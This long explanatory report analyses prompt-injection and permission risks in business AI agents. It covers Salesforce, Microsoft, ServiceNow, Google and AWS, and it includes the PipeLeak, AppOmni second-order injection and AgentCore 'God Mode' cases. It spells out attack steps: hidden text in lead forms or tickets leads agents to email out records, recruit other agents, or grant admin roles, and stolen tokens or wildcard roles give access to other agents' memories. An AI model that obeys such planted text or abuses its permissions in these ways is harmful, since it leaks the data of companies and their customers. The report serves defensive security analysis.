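The body of VentureBeat's article does not support the claim that data still leaked after the patch. It says the leak happened during Capsule's testing, when the safety mechanisms raised a flag, and it describes no test after the patch. It also advises customers to look for signs of an attack between 24 November, when Capsule found the flaw, and 15 January. That advice makes sense only if the patch fixed the flaw. CSO Online also reports the leak as part of the original findings and then describes the patch as complete.

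The most likely explanation is that Claw Times took the headline literally. But the question remains unsettled, because neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports that anyone repeated the attack after 15 January and saw it fail, as Zenity did with its own attack in 2025. Even a retest in which the attack failed would cover only the text that Capsule used.

### PipeLeak

Many companies that use Salesforce have a form on their website for people interested in their products. Salesforce turns each submission into a lead, a record of a potential customer. In PipeLeak, the attacker submitted one of these forms with instructions for the agent in it, and didn't need an account to do so.

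The instructions had no effect until an employee asked the Agentforce agent to review or process that lead. According to CSO Online, the agent then treated them as part of the employee's request, used one of its functions to retrieve information about other leads, and sent it out by email. The employee saw no sign that data had left the company.

Zenity's attack worked within seconds, whereas an attacker using PipeLeak had to wait for somebody to open the right record. The delay also helped the attacker, because by the time the agent read the hostile text, the text was in the company's own database and the request to read it came from a trusted employee. A rule about who may trigger the agent, like the one Zenity recommends for email, would not have stopped PipeLeak.

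Capsule's researchers found no limit on how much the agent would send. "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM," the company's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat. His claim goes further than the demonstration CSO Online describes, in which a single form led the agent to send out many lead records. The agent might also have sent contracts or support cases, depending on which other tools its maker had attached.

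Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the data leak "configuration-specific" because customers could have turned on a setting that requires human approval of the agent's actions. Capsule objected that an agent that needs approval for everything is no longer autonomous, and that the default settings were insecure. The two companies disagree partly about who should have prevented the leak. Customers who kept the defaults had not knowingly chosen to let a stranger trigger emails by submitting a form, but they had given the agent an email tool.

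It is also unclear what Salesforce changed. VentureBeat reports that Salesforce had blocked the route used by ForcedLeak, an earlier attack through lead forms that sent data to a web address, but had left the email route open. Claw Times quotes Salesforce as saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described", and reports that human confirmation was now the default for actions involving email. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) also mentions patches from both companies, but that entry is an AI-generated summary and is weak evidence. If Claw Times is right, a newly built agent should now ask for confirmation before it sends an email, although the injection could still occur.

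A later attack, SalesBleed, supports that caution. It also began with hidden text in a public lead form, and Zenity reported it to Salesforce in June 2026. A stranger's form could therefore still take over an Agentforce agent about two months after PipeLeak became public. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the text made an agent look up company names and deal sizes, and that the same tool could typically reach accounts and contacts as well. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August by closing the route through which the data left. Poireault mentions no change to how agents read leads, so a form may still be able to take over an agent.

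### What the leaking agents had in common

It is dangerous for an AI assistant to have access to private data, read untrusted content and be able to communicate with the outside world all at once. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", as Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains. All four agents have it.

| Agent | Who could write to it | What it could read | Where it could send data | Status |
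|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs' customer-service agent | Anyone who knew the inbox's address | The account file and Salesforce records | Any email address | Microsoft blocked the tested emails in April 2025 |
| Tenable's travel agent | Anyone in the chat | Every booking, with card details | The chat reply | Depends on how the maker sets up the tools |
| ShareLeak | Anyone who could fill in the form | Customer data in SharePoint lists | The attacker's email address | Microsoft patched it in January 2026; no published retest |
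| PipeLeak | Anyone who could fill in the lead form | Lead records | The attacker's email address | Reports conflict on the repair |

Paz told VentureBeat that any agent that meets the same three conditions is exploitable. According to the article, most agents in everyday use meet them, because the combination makes agents useful. The article gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible for customer service, where a company cannot stop strangers from writing in without giving up the service.

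The remaining options are to limit what the agent can read or where it can send data, and the better choice depends on the agent's job. Zenity's agent needed to write only to colleagues, so its maker could have blocked outside recipients without affecting its work. VentureBeat gives similar advice for agents that process SharePoint forms. The travel agent had to answer the person in the chat, so the limit had to be on which bookings it could open.

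An agent that follows up sales leads is harder to restrict, because writing to people outside the company may be part of its work. Limiting it to the email address on the lead would not help, because the attacker typed that address into the form. The maker could instead let the agent read only the lead it is working on, but then employees could not ask it to compare customers.

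## Whose permissions does an agent built in business software use?

The data an injected instruction can expose depends partly on which account the agent's tools sign in with. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow and Salesforce Agentforce, this can be the user's account or the agent's own. Copilot Studio also lets everyone who uses an agent act with its builder's access.

### Maker and end-user credentials in Copilot Studio

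A Copilot Studio tool often has to sign in to another system, for example to look up a support ticket in ServiceNow. If the agent's maker chooses maker credentials, the tool signs in with the maker's account for everyone who talks to the agent. If the maker chooses end-user credentials, each person signs in with their own account, and the tool can do only what that account permits. Microsoft warns that maker credentials could let a user retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account permits.

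Makers can have an ordinary reason to take that risk. In January 2026, a maker named Duffy wrote on Microsoft's support forum that his agent's users needed answers containing data from ServiceNow. He had read-only access and wanted the agent to use it for every user. Switching the tool to maker credentials worked. The agent could not change anything in ServiceNow through his account, but anyone who could chat with it could potentially see any data that he could read and the tool could fetch.

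By default, Copilot Studio allows both end-user and maker credentials. It is less clear which kind a newly added tool starts with. In a February 2026 article on common mistakes, Microsoft writes that tools use end-user credentials unless the maker changes the setting, which brings up a warning. It also writes that the maker's sign-in is the default for "certain tools", which it does not name. A maker who doesn't check the setting might therefore end up with either.

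An administrator can turn off maker credentials for a whole environment, a workspace that holds a set of agents under shared rules. Every tool of every agent there then switches to end-user credentials, including in agents that people already use. This includes Power Automate flows, which are automated sequences of steps that an agent can run as a tool. The setting also stops tools from using other stored secrets, such as the API keys that programs use as passwords.

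The drawback is that a user must be present to sign in. Some agents, including Zenity's customer-service agent, start on a schedule or when an email arrives. They have no user to sign in, so their tool calls fail. Turning off maker credentials can therefore disable the agents that process outsiders' messages unsupervised, which are also among the most exposed to prompt injection.

Microsoft is working on triggers that run with the end user's credentials instead of the maker's, so that an agent can work in the background on a particular user's behalf. A Microsoft notice reproduced on the site itelio set 30 July 2026 for the public preview, and Microsoft's roadmap (2026) gives January 2027 for the general release. A stranger's email could still lead such an agent to misuse the access of the employee it is running for.

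Another new check is meant to stop makers from sharing agents that run on the maker's own credentials. A notice on itelio listed the preview for 24 July 2026, and Microsoft planned a general release in September. The check would help with an agent like Duffy's, whose users reach data through someone else's account. It might not help with an agent like Zenity's, which a stranger could start by email even if the maker had shared it with no one.

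Microsoft has postponed the general release of the administrator's control several times. It first promised the control for autumn 2025, in a notice that itelio reproduces. The date was 19 September in another notice, copied in Handsontek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, and 30 October in a further copy on itelio. Microsoft's 2026 release plan listed the control as in preview since 3 September 2025 and moved the general release to August 2026. The roadmap entry that Microsoft (2026) published in July still listed it as "in development", and a later notice on itelio gave the date as 25 August.

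Microsoft's documentation explains how to use the control without calling it a preview. This difference is less important because customers can already use a feature in preview. None of these publications confirms that the general release took place in August, so administrators should check that the setting is available in their own environment before relying on it.

### How far one injected request can reach

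Suppose a company's support agent has one tool, which can query a table of 20,000 customer records. The agent also reads the company's public help forum, where an attacker has posted instructions to collect every record. If the agent follows those instructions, the tool gets the same request no matter who is using the agent.

Let P be the set of actions that the tool's sign-in permits, such as reading a particular record. Let T be the set of actions that the agent's tools can carry out. The request can reach only what is in both sets:

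R = P ∩ T

| Whose sign-in the tool uses | What that person may read (P) | What the tool can query (T) | What the request can reach (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's | 20,000 customer records and 800 staff files | 20,000 customer records | 20,000 customer records |
| A customer's | Their own record | 20,000 customer records | 1 customer record |
| A support supervisor's | 20,000 customer records | 20,000 customer records | 20,000 customer records |

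The agent can't open the maker's 800 staff files because it has no tool for doing so. But with the maker's credentials, it can reach 20,000 records instead of one during a customer's conversation. The attacker may not need the forum post, since they could open the chat and ask for the records directly.

With end-user credentials, the planted post can expose only one record when a customer uses the agent, so the attacker would have to collect records one customer at a time. But if the agent reads the post while answering a question from the support supervisor, the post can again expose all 20,000 records. The credentials still work as intended in this case, because the supervisor is allowed to read all those records.

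R is an upper limit, since the model might ignore the post and the attacker still needs a way to get the data out. At Zenity's estimate of about 100 rows per message, extracting the whole table would take about 200 messages.

The company could also reduce R by limiting the tool to the record of the customer whose ticket the supervisor is working on. R would then be one record, even with the supervisor's sign-in. As Tenable's travel agent showed, this works only if the surrounding software, not the model, selects the record.

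Microsoft uses a similar overlap in its AI development toolkit for another business product, where an agent needs both its own permissions and the user's. A low-privileged user therefore cannot use the agent to read an item they may not read themselves, even if the agent's own permissions allow it. The result in the supervisor's case would be the same as before, unless the company had given the agent fewer permissions than the supervisor has.

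### Agents with their own accounts

In Salesforce Agentforce, the account an agent runs under depends mainly on the type of agent. An employee agent runs as the logged-in user, according to Salesforce's implementation guide. This is equivalent to using end-user credentials. In its training material, Salesforce gives the example of a manager and an employee who use the same agent but each see only the data their role permits.

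A service agent, which answers customers, runs under its own user account, much as software in Google's cloud runs under a service account. A visitor to a shop's website often has no account in the shop's Salesforce system, so the agent cannot use the visitor's permissions. Instead, an administrator chooses which objects (roughly, tables) and fields the agent can access, and Salesforce's *Setting Up Your First AI-Powered Service Agent* advises granting the minimum.

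The administrator must also verify customers' identities. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* divides an agent's actions into public ones, such as answering questions about company policy, and private ones, such as changing account details. Private actions require the customer to sign in, but the administrator has to set up the sign-in.

To reduce the reach in the support example, the customer has to sign in and the private action has to use the customer's verified identity to select the record. With a sign-in alone, P would still depend on the agent's account. Salesforce recommends something similar, which is to pass a user's identifier securely into private actions and check it there.

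Employees can also gain access they should not have by using an agent that runs under an account with broad permissions. Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can read all of a company's sales opportunities, used by employees who cannot open those records themselves. Obsidian sells security products for business software, but this risk follows from how such accounts work. The effect is the same as with maker credentials, although the account does not belong to any one person.

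ServiceNow offers a similar choice for each agent and for each agentic workflow, a process in which one or more agents work towards a set goal. Under the default, which ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls "dynamic user", the agent takes on the roles of whoever started it. The alternative is an "AI user", a separate account with fixed roles. ServiceNow recommends this only when an agent needs more access than the person using it. An AI user can therefore let a junior employee's request succeed when their own roles wouldn't allow it.

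An administrator has to set who may start an agent separately from what the agent may do. ServiceNow uses access control lists (ACLs) to control who may start one. On new installations, according to ServiceNow, nobody can use an agent until an administrator sets its list. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns that people commonly mistake these lists for limits on the agent's actions. A strict list can keep most employees from starting an agent, but it does not restrict what the agent does once an authorised person has started it.

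The identity also carries over from one component to the next. If a workflow runs as an AI user and calls an agent, ServiceNow decides whether the agent may start by checking the AI user's roles rather than those of the employee who started the workflow. If the AI user has roles the employee lacks, the workflow can therefore start agents that the employee could not have started directly.

Microsoft also gives every new Copilot Studio agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, and administrators can no longer opt out. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, published on 30 November 2026, found that Microsoft's pages give different start dates for this, May and July. According to Microsoft, an agent can use its identity to connect to systems such as SharePoint, and the directory records the agent's creator as its sponsor. Since October, a preview has also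 let an agent have a full user account with its own mailbox.

A separate identity lets a company see in its logs that an agent took an action, and limit the agent without limiting its maker. It does not by itself narrow the agent's permissions. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from 11 November 2026, tells administrators to distinguish between agents that use their own identity, agents that act on behalf of a user, and agents that have a user account, because the access rules differ. It also recommends a short list of approved connectors, the links through which tools reach other systems. Such a list limits an agent's reach, keeping T in the formula small, even if the agent's permissions, P, grow.

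| Platform | How an agent uses the current user's permissions | How it can use another account | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | End-user credentials | Maker credentials or the agent's own identity | Makers may choose either kind of credentials; Microsoft's accounts of the starting setting conflict |
| ServiceNow | Dynamic user | AI user with fixed roles | Dynamic user |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Employee agent | Service agent with its own user account | Depends on the type of agent |

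### An administrator's agent and a stranger's ticket

In 2025, Aaron Costello, who led research at the security firm AppOmni, tested how an attacker could exploit a ServiceNow Now Assist agent that runs with the permissions of a privileged user. AppOmni calls the attack second-order prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection in which one user stores instructions in a record and waits for a more privileged user's agent to read it.

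Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. The categorising agent could read and summarise support tickets. The record agent could read, create and update tickets and other task records. He then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's.

As the ordinary user, Costello submitted a ticket with hidden instructions in its description. The instructions told any agent reading the ticket to copy into it the description of another ticket that the user could not open. If the agent could not do this itself, it was to look for another agent that could.

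The administrator then had the categorising agent work on the new ticket. The agent followed the planted instructions and recruited the record agent, which opened the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket. The user could now read the restricted text in their own ticket.

The stolen data left through the ticket itself, so the attacker did not need an email tool or an outside server. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator, who was allowed to read the restricted ticket and edit the other one. If they had run with the ordinary user's permissions, the record agent could not have opened the restricted ticket.

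In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give an ordinary user the administrator role. This is more serious than copying one ticket, because the attacker could then sign in and use the new role without any agent. Where the ServiceNow installation could send email, he also got agents to email data out.

### How the agents found each other

No maker had connected the categorising agent to the record agent. ServiceNow's agent discovery feature lets an agent call on others when it cannot complete a task alone. A background component manages the work and passes tasks to agents. When it needs help, another component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable agent.

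The search depended on three settings, all of which allowed discovery by default when Costello ran his tests:

- The language model had to support discovery, as both of the models that customers could choose did.
- The agents had to belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team when a maker published them to the same chat assistant, often without the maker noticing.
- The agent that was to help had to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked agents this way when a maker published them.

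Discovery makes T larger because an injected instruction could reach the combined tools of every discoverable agent in the team. A maker who reviewed only the categorising agent would have seen that it read and summarised tickets, which sounds fairly harmless. But if that agent's tools are T₁ and the record agent's are T₂, the reach becomes P ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂), and P was the administrator's very broad set of permissions.

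AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one job. The categorising agent could still have read the planted instructions, but it could not have used the record agent. The attack also worked only because the tools ran without a person approving each action.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News in November 2025, "It isn't a bug in the AI," and blamed the default settings.

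ServiceNow's position describes the software reasonably well, since customers could change all the settings involved and the agents never exceeded the administrator's permissions. It defends the default settings less well, because an administrator who asked for a ticket to be categorised had not asked for another ticket to be copied, and might not have known that the record agent could take part.

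AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, does not report how often the attack succeeded. Costello also chose which agents to place together. His experiment shows that the attack was possible with ready-made agents and default discovery settings, but it gives little evidence of how many companies had a similar setup.

### Limiting what a privileged user's agent can do

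In December 2025, ServiceNow introduced role masking, a restriction that addresses part of this problem. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, makers now have to configure it when they set up an agent that runs as a dynamic user. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated on 19 November 2026, explains that the agent gets only those of the user's roles that are also on the agent's approved list.

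If U is what the user's roles permit and M is what the approved roles permit, the agent's reach is now roughly U ∩ M ∩ T. An administrator may have dozens of roles, but an agent approved for only a ticket-handling role would run with that role alone when the administrator uses it. A user who lacks the role would not gain it by using the agent.

Costello ran his tests before role masking existed. Role masking would probably have stopped an agent from making an ordinary user an administrator, unless someone had put a role with that power on the agent's approved list. It might not have stopped the record agent from copying one ticket into another. That agent needs a role that lets it read and update tickets, and if the role covers both tickets, the agent could still copy one into the other.

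The outcome could depend on which mask, or narrower set of roles, applies. ServiceNow's documentation describes how a mask carries over from a workflow to an agent and then to its tools, but that sequence does not cover an agent recruited through discovery. If the categorising agent's mask also applied to any agent it recruited, and that mask only allowed reading, the record agent could not have changed the attacker's ticket.

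Administrators can also bypass the restriction by giving an agent an approved list that allows all roles, although ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* advises against it. Role masking does not apply to agents that run as AI users, because they keep all the roles of their fixed account. To limit such an agent, a company has to remove roles from the account itself.

Agents on ServiceNow still work together. ServiceNow's *Explore AI agents*, also updated on 19 November 2026, describes a password reset that uses four agents: one interprets the request, one verifies the account, one runs a security check and one resets the password. Splitting the job can keep each agent's tools and roles narrow. But if the agent that interprets requests can call the one that resets passwords, anyone reviewing its permissions has to consider both agents.

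## How much of a cloud account can a compromised agent reach by default?

Developers who need more than a low-code builder can write an agent's code themselves and have Google or Amazon run it. Google's service for this is Agent Runtime, which was called Vertex AI Agent Engine when researchers tested it, and Amazon's is AgentCore Runtime. Agents on these services usually run under a machine identity instead of a user's sign-in. If the developer doesn't choose an identity, the platform or its set-up tool supplies one. In tests published in early 2026, these default identities could read much more than a single agent was likely to need.

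An injected instruction can reach only what the agent's tools and its identity's permissions both allow (R = P ∩ T), because a misled model has to act through those tools. An attacker who runs their own code inside the agent can take the identity's credentials and call the cloud's services directly. The tools no longer limit this attacker, who can reach everything the identity's permissions allow (R = P).

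### How the platforms assign identities

By default, an agent on Google's service runs as a service agent, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. All agents in a project share this identity unless they are configured to use another.

If one agent needs more access, an administrator can add roles to the service agent, but every other agent that uses the service agent gains those roles too. Suppose a company has a lunch-menu agent and a payroll agent in one project. If an administrator gives the service agent access to the salary database because the payroll agent needs it, the lunch-menu agent can open the database as well.

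On AgentCore, each agent runs under an execution role. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes how the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program for deploying agents, creates this role if the developer does not name an existing one. The toolkit derives the role's name from the agent's name, so the lunch-menu and payroll agents would have separate roles. But separate roles prevent the agents from accessing each other's resources only if each role's policy is limited to that agent's own resources. A policy can instead contain a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for every resource of a given type.

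### What Google's service agent could read

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested Google's default in *Double Agents*, a study published in March 2026. The researchers wrote a malicious agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and deployed it themselves. Whenever somebody called the agent, one of its tools requested credentials from the metadata service, the internal address that Varonis also reached from Dialogflow, and returned the service agent's access token.

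This token was far more useful than the one Varonis obtained. Anyone holding it could list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every file in them. Buckets are containers for files in Google's cloud storage, and companies use them for anything from website images to database backups. The test agent needed none of these files. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists allow reading files but not changing or deleting them.

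The token also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers used it to download restricted container images (the stored packages from which containers start) that make up the core of Google's agent service. An ordinary user account could not open these images. The researchers also used the token to discover that other restricted images existed.

Google runs each deployed agent in a separate project that it manages, and the token also gave access to storage there. The researchers found deployment files that named further internal buckets, but they lacked permission to open the one they tried. They also found the agent's code saved in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. Unit 42 warned that someone who altered such a file might gain lasting access to the agent, but it did not test this.

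The leaked material on Google's side was program code and infrastructure details, and Unit 42 reports no access to other customers' data. Google told the researchers that its controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images. If so, an attacker could not have used the token to plant code in the software that other customers' agents run on.

### What permission to update an agent included

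Two months earlier, the security firm XM Cyber had reached the same service agent by changing an existing agent. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) started with the aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update permission, which lets a developer publish a new version of an agent, and added hostile code to a currency-conversion tool. When a user's request led the agent to call the tool, the code gave them control of the machine running the agent, from which they could obtain the service agent's token.

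Updating an agent involves first placing its code in a storage bucket. The researchers found that a public bucket in any account would do, so an attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's project. The token still gave read access to all of that project's buckets. It also gave access to every chat session and to the agents' memories, which hold what an agent keeps from one conversation to the next. The permissions XM Cyber lists include updating sessions, so an attacker might have been able to alter conversations as well as read them.

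Shparaga and Hasson describe this as a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gains permissions that updating an agent does not require. As in Rogue Agent, anyone who could edit an agent could also run code alongside other people's data.

Google told XM Cyber that the service was "working as intended" but forwarded the report to its product team. Google's answer has some logic, because an agent's tools are program code. Anyone allowed to update the agent must be able to change that code, and cloud code normally runs with the permissions of the identity attached to it.

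Google's rules for other service accounts weaken this defence. According to Google's set-up instructions, if a customer creates a service account for an agent to use in place of the default, the person who deploys the agent must hold a role that specifically allows them to use that account. XM Cyber mentions no such requirement for the default service agent. An administrator could therefore give a contractor permission to update one agent without deciding to let the contractor read the project's files.

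### Why a token for Gmail did not open Gmail

The token in Unit 42's test carried OAuth scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. A scope is a limit attached to a token that determines which Google services the token may be used with. It does not grant access to anybody's data. For that, the identity behind the token also needs permission to open the particular mailbox or file. If S is what the scopes allow, the attacker's reach is:

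R = P ∩ S

By default, the service agent had no permissions for Workspace, Google's suite of email, calendar and document services. Unit 42 therefore did not gain access to any company's email, and it calls the lack of permissions an effective security boundary. However, it is concerned that customers could not narrow the scopes. If an administrator had later given the service agent access to a shared drive, the scopes would not have stopped an attacker with a stolen token from reaching that drive.

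In XM Cyber's second finding, by contrast, scopes were narrower than permissions. It concerned Ray on Vertex AI, a Google service that uses the open-source library Ray to spread heavy computing jobs over a group of machines. Someone with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could use Google's console to open a command line with full control of the group's main machine, and from there take the token of a different service agent.

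This service agent's role let it obtain tokens for other service accounts, which might have let an attacker take over much of the project, but the token's scopes blocked that. The scopes still let the token read and write files in storage and data in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets, so a person with a role meant only for viewing could change a company's data. Google gave the same answer about Ray as about updating agents.

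### What Amazon's starter toolkit allowed

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a similar study of the AgentCore starter toolkit. The role that the toolkit created automatically had wildcards in four places, which together gave one agent power over all the others in the same AWS account. Unit 42 calls this "Agent God Mode".

| What the role could use | What an attacker who controlled one agent could do |
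|---|---|
| Every memory store | Read other agents' stored conversations, or add false entries |
| Every code interpreter | Run code with another interpreter's permissions |
| Every agent runtime | Start another agent and give it instructions |
| Every container image | Download other agents' code, and that of unrelated programs |

AgentCore did present one obstacle. To open another agent's memory, an attacker needs the identifier of its memory store, which is hard to guess. The wildcard over container images removed this obstacle. If the company from the earlier example had used the toolkit for both its agents, the attack could have gone like this:

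1. The attacker gains control of the lunch-menu agent and uses its role to download the payroll agent's container image.
2. A configuration file inside the image contains the identifier of the payroll agent's memory store.
3. With the identifier, the attacker uses the lunch-menu agent's role to read what employees have told the payroll agent.

The attacker could also write to the memory store. Unlike a session's virtual machine, the store remains after the session ends, and the payroll agent will use it in later conversations. A false entry can therefore work like an indirect prompt injection repeated across conversations.

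The attacker could instead use the wildcard over runtimes to have the lunch-menu agent send a request to the payroll agent, which would carry it out with its own tools and permissions. The request might not look unusual, since one agent may have good reasons to call another.

Kennedy Torkura, co-founder of the security firm Mitigant, repeated the work in June. Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, writes that Unit 42 had demonstrated the attacks on images and memory, and that Mitigant tested all four attacks. Mitigant put an attacking agent and a victim agent in one AWS account. After setup, the attacks took less than a minute, and a single request returned the victim's conversation history.

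This is good evidence that AWS enforced the role's permissions as broadly as they were written. However, Mitigant built both agents and sells the attack simulation it used. Neither company estimates how many real AWS accounts contain agents with such a role.

### How an agent borrows a code interpreter's permissions

An AgentCore code interpreter is a separate environment where an agent can run code, for example to calculate totals from a spreadsheet. It has its own execution role, so code the agent sends it runs with the interpreter's permissions rather than the agent's.

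Suppose the payroll agent's interpreter may read a bucket of salary files, but the lunch-menu agent's own role may not. An attacker who controls the lunch-menu agent sends the payroll interpreter code that opens the files. AWS checks that the lunch-menu agent may use the interpreter, which the wildcard allows, and that the interpreter may read the bucket, which its role allows. Neither check covers whether the lunch-menu agent may read the bucket.

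If A is what the agent's own role permits, and C₁ to Cₙ are what the roles of the interpreters it can use permit, the attacker's reach grows to:

R = A ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

Torkura points out that the attacker benefits from this only if at least one interpreter has permissions the agent lacks. If every interpreter in the account has a minimal role, the formula adds nothing to A.

Giving interpreters their own roles is sensible because a language model writes much of the code that runs there, and a developer can protect the rest of the system by giving the interpreter fewer permissions than the agent. This becomes dangerous when any agent can use any interpreter. The remedy is to let each agent use only its own. Isolating interpreters from the internet is not a full substitute, because Unit 42 had already shown that data could leave an isolated interpreter through domain-name lookups.

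### Amazon's reply

Unit 42 reported the toolkit's permissions to Amazon on 17 November 2025, and Amazon sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. Amazon did not dispute the findings. Its security team said the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

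A broad role helps developers build a prototype quickly, and AWS customers can replace it before real users arrive. But developers got the role by leaving out an option, and could deploy successfully without having read the warning, which weakens Amazon's position. Test agents also posed a risk because the wildcards covered the whole AWS account. An experimental agent that shared an account with production agents could reach the production agents' resources.

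### Comparing the defaults

| | Google's default service agent | Role created by Amazon's starter toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | All agents in the project that keep the default | Each agent has its own, with the same broad permissions |
| Company files | Every storage bucket in the project, for reading | None listed by Unit 42, except through a code interpreter or another agent |
| Other agents' conversations | All sessions and memories in the project | All memory stores in the account, given their identifiers |
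| Program code | Some restricted Google images | Every container image in the account |
| What the attacker already had | Permission to deploy an agent (Unit 42) or to update one (XM Cyber) | Control of one agent with the toolkit's role |
| Provider's response | Clearer documentation, and advice to use a customer-created account | Warnings in the documentation, and advice to write a custom role |

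Google's default was more dangerous for a company with many sensitive files and only one or two agents, because it exposed the files regardless of what the agents were for. Amazon's default was most damaging in an account with many agents, especially if some had powerful tools or interpreters.

Unit 42 deployed its own malicious agent on Google, XM Cyber assumed an attacker who could already update an agent, and both AgentCore studies assumed the attacker already controlled the first agent. None of the studies began with an email or a web form, so their results show how far an attacker could get after a break-in, but not how likely the break-in is.

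An attacker could get in through a stolen developer account. Unit 42 suggests that a developer could also download a ready-made agent from the internet and deploy it without knowing that it contains hostile code. A stranger's injected text could probably do the same only if the agent had a tool for running code or system commands, or one that could be made to fetch the agent's credentials. Zenity's customer-service agent, whose tools looked up records and sent email, would not have given its attacker access to the account's other resources.

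### What new agents on Google receive

Google still assigns the shared service agent to new agents unless the developer chooses something else. Google recommends a newer option in its documentation, but neither Unit 42 nor Google, in its set-up instructions, reports that the service agent has lost its access to storage. Google changed how its development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's test code may no longer work, but that change would not by itself reduce the service agent's permissions. Google's documentation lists the current permissions.

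Customers have two ways to avoid the default. Google suggested one of them to Unit 42, which calls it "Bring Your Own Service Account". The customer creates a service account and gives it a basic role for using the agent platform, plus whatever permissions the agent's code needs. The payroll agent's account could then open the salary database but no storage buckets. This works best with one account for each agent, because agents that share an account also share its permissions.

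Google now recommends using an agent identity, which belongs to one agent and exists only as long as that agent does. The developer has to request one when creating the agent. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced that agent identities for Agent Runtime were generally available, but its *Managing access for deployed agents* still labels them a preview.

An agent identity starts with two narrow roles. One lets the agent write logs and call models, and the other gives it access only to its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. With these roles alone, neither Unit 42's nor XM Cyber's code could have read the project's buckets or other agents' conversations.

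Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that Google also ties the identity's token to the environment where the agent runs. An attacker who copies the token to another computer gets an error when using it there. Developers can turn this protection off, but Google strongly discourages it. The protection is less useful against hostile code that stays inside the agent, which can presumably use the token from there, so the narrow roles matter more in that case.

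Administrators can also undo much of the benefit, because Google lets them grant a role to every agent in a project at once. Google advises doing this for common needs and granting access to data agent by agent. One of its examples of a common role is for "sessions, and memory", but the documentation is unclear about whether that role is limited to each agent's own conversations, as the default role is. A company should check this before following the example.

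### What new agents on Amazon receive

AWS now directs new projects away from the starter toolkit to another command-line program, the AgentCore CLI. It also publishes sample execution roles that are much narrower than the one Unit 42 examined. Neither of the two sample roles in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* grants access to memory stores, code interpreters or other agents' runtimes. The sample for agents that developers deploy directly as code also grants no access to container images.

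The sample for agents deployed as containers still lets an agent download images from every repository in the account's region. An attacker could therefore take the payroll agent's image and find any secrets in it, but could not use the memory identifier, because the role has no permission to read memory. AWS's page on the toolkit shows how to limit downloads to the agent's own repository. Torkura also advises developers to keep secrets and identifiers out of images and supply them when the agent starts.

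Another permission in the container sample lets the agent request a token for a named user without proof from an identity provider that the user has signed in. Hostile code inside the agent could presumably supply any user's name. Where users sign in through an identity provider, AWS recommends that production systems refuse these requests and issue tokens only with proof of sign-in.

These samples do not establish what permissions a new agent gets. AWS does not publish the execution role that the AgentCore CLI generates, and says that no single least-privilege policy suits every project because projects use different components. An earlier version of the AWS documentation warned that policies created by the CLI were for development and testing and granted broad access. Developers who use the CLI, or who used the starter toolkit in the past, therefore need to read the generated role to know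 what their agent can access. Unit 42 reports only that AWS changed its documentation, so older roles probably keep their wildcards until a customer replaces them.

In August 2026, AWS (2026) introduced another source of automatic roles, an account setting called role manager that creates roles for several of its services. When it is on, AgentCore attaches a role to a new agent unless the developer chooses a different one. According to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, the setting is off by default for most accounts but on for those opened through AWS's new sign-up experience, whose customers cannot turn it off until they activate advanced features.

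Role manager creates roles from templates. A template for a defined task grants only the access that task needs, while one for open-ended work, such as running a customer's own code, grants broad access to AWS services. An AgentCore agent is a customer's own code, so it might get a broad template, as functions on Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, already do. But the directory in AWS's *Overview of role templates* does not list AgentCore, so its template is unknown. If AgentCore uses the broad template, a new agent could reach more of the account than one with the starter toolkit's role. AWS recommends inspecting a template before relying on it, and a customer can also open the finished role in the console and remove permissions the agent does not need.

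## How does data get out when outbound connections are restricted?

An attacker who has reached a company's data through an agent still needs a route to send it out. Platforms therefore restrict where an agent, its code or the user's browser can connect. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got data past such restrictions on Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon's AgentCore and Google's Dialogflow CX. The restrictions blocked most connections, but each left one route open.

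### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma, which sells security for AI agents, disclosed ForcedLeak on 25 September 2025 in a report that Nytro (2025) reposted in full on a security forum as *ForcedLeak*. The attack began with instructions in a public lead form, as did the later PipeLeak attack. The agent only had to write a reply to an employee who asked about the lead, whereas PipeLeak needed an agent with an email tool.

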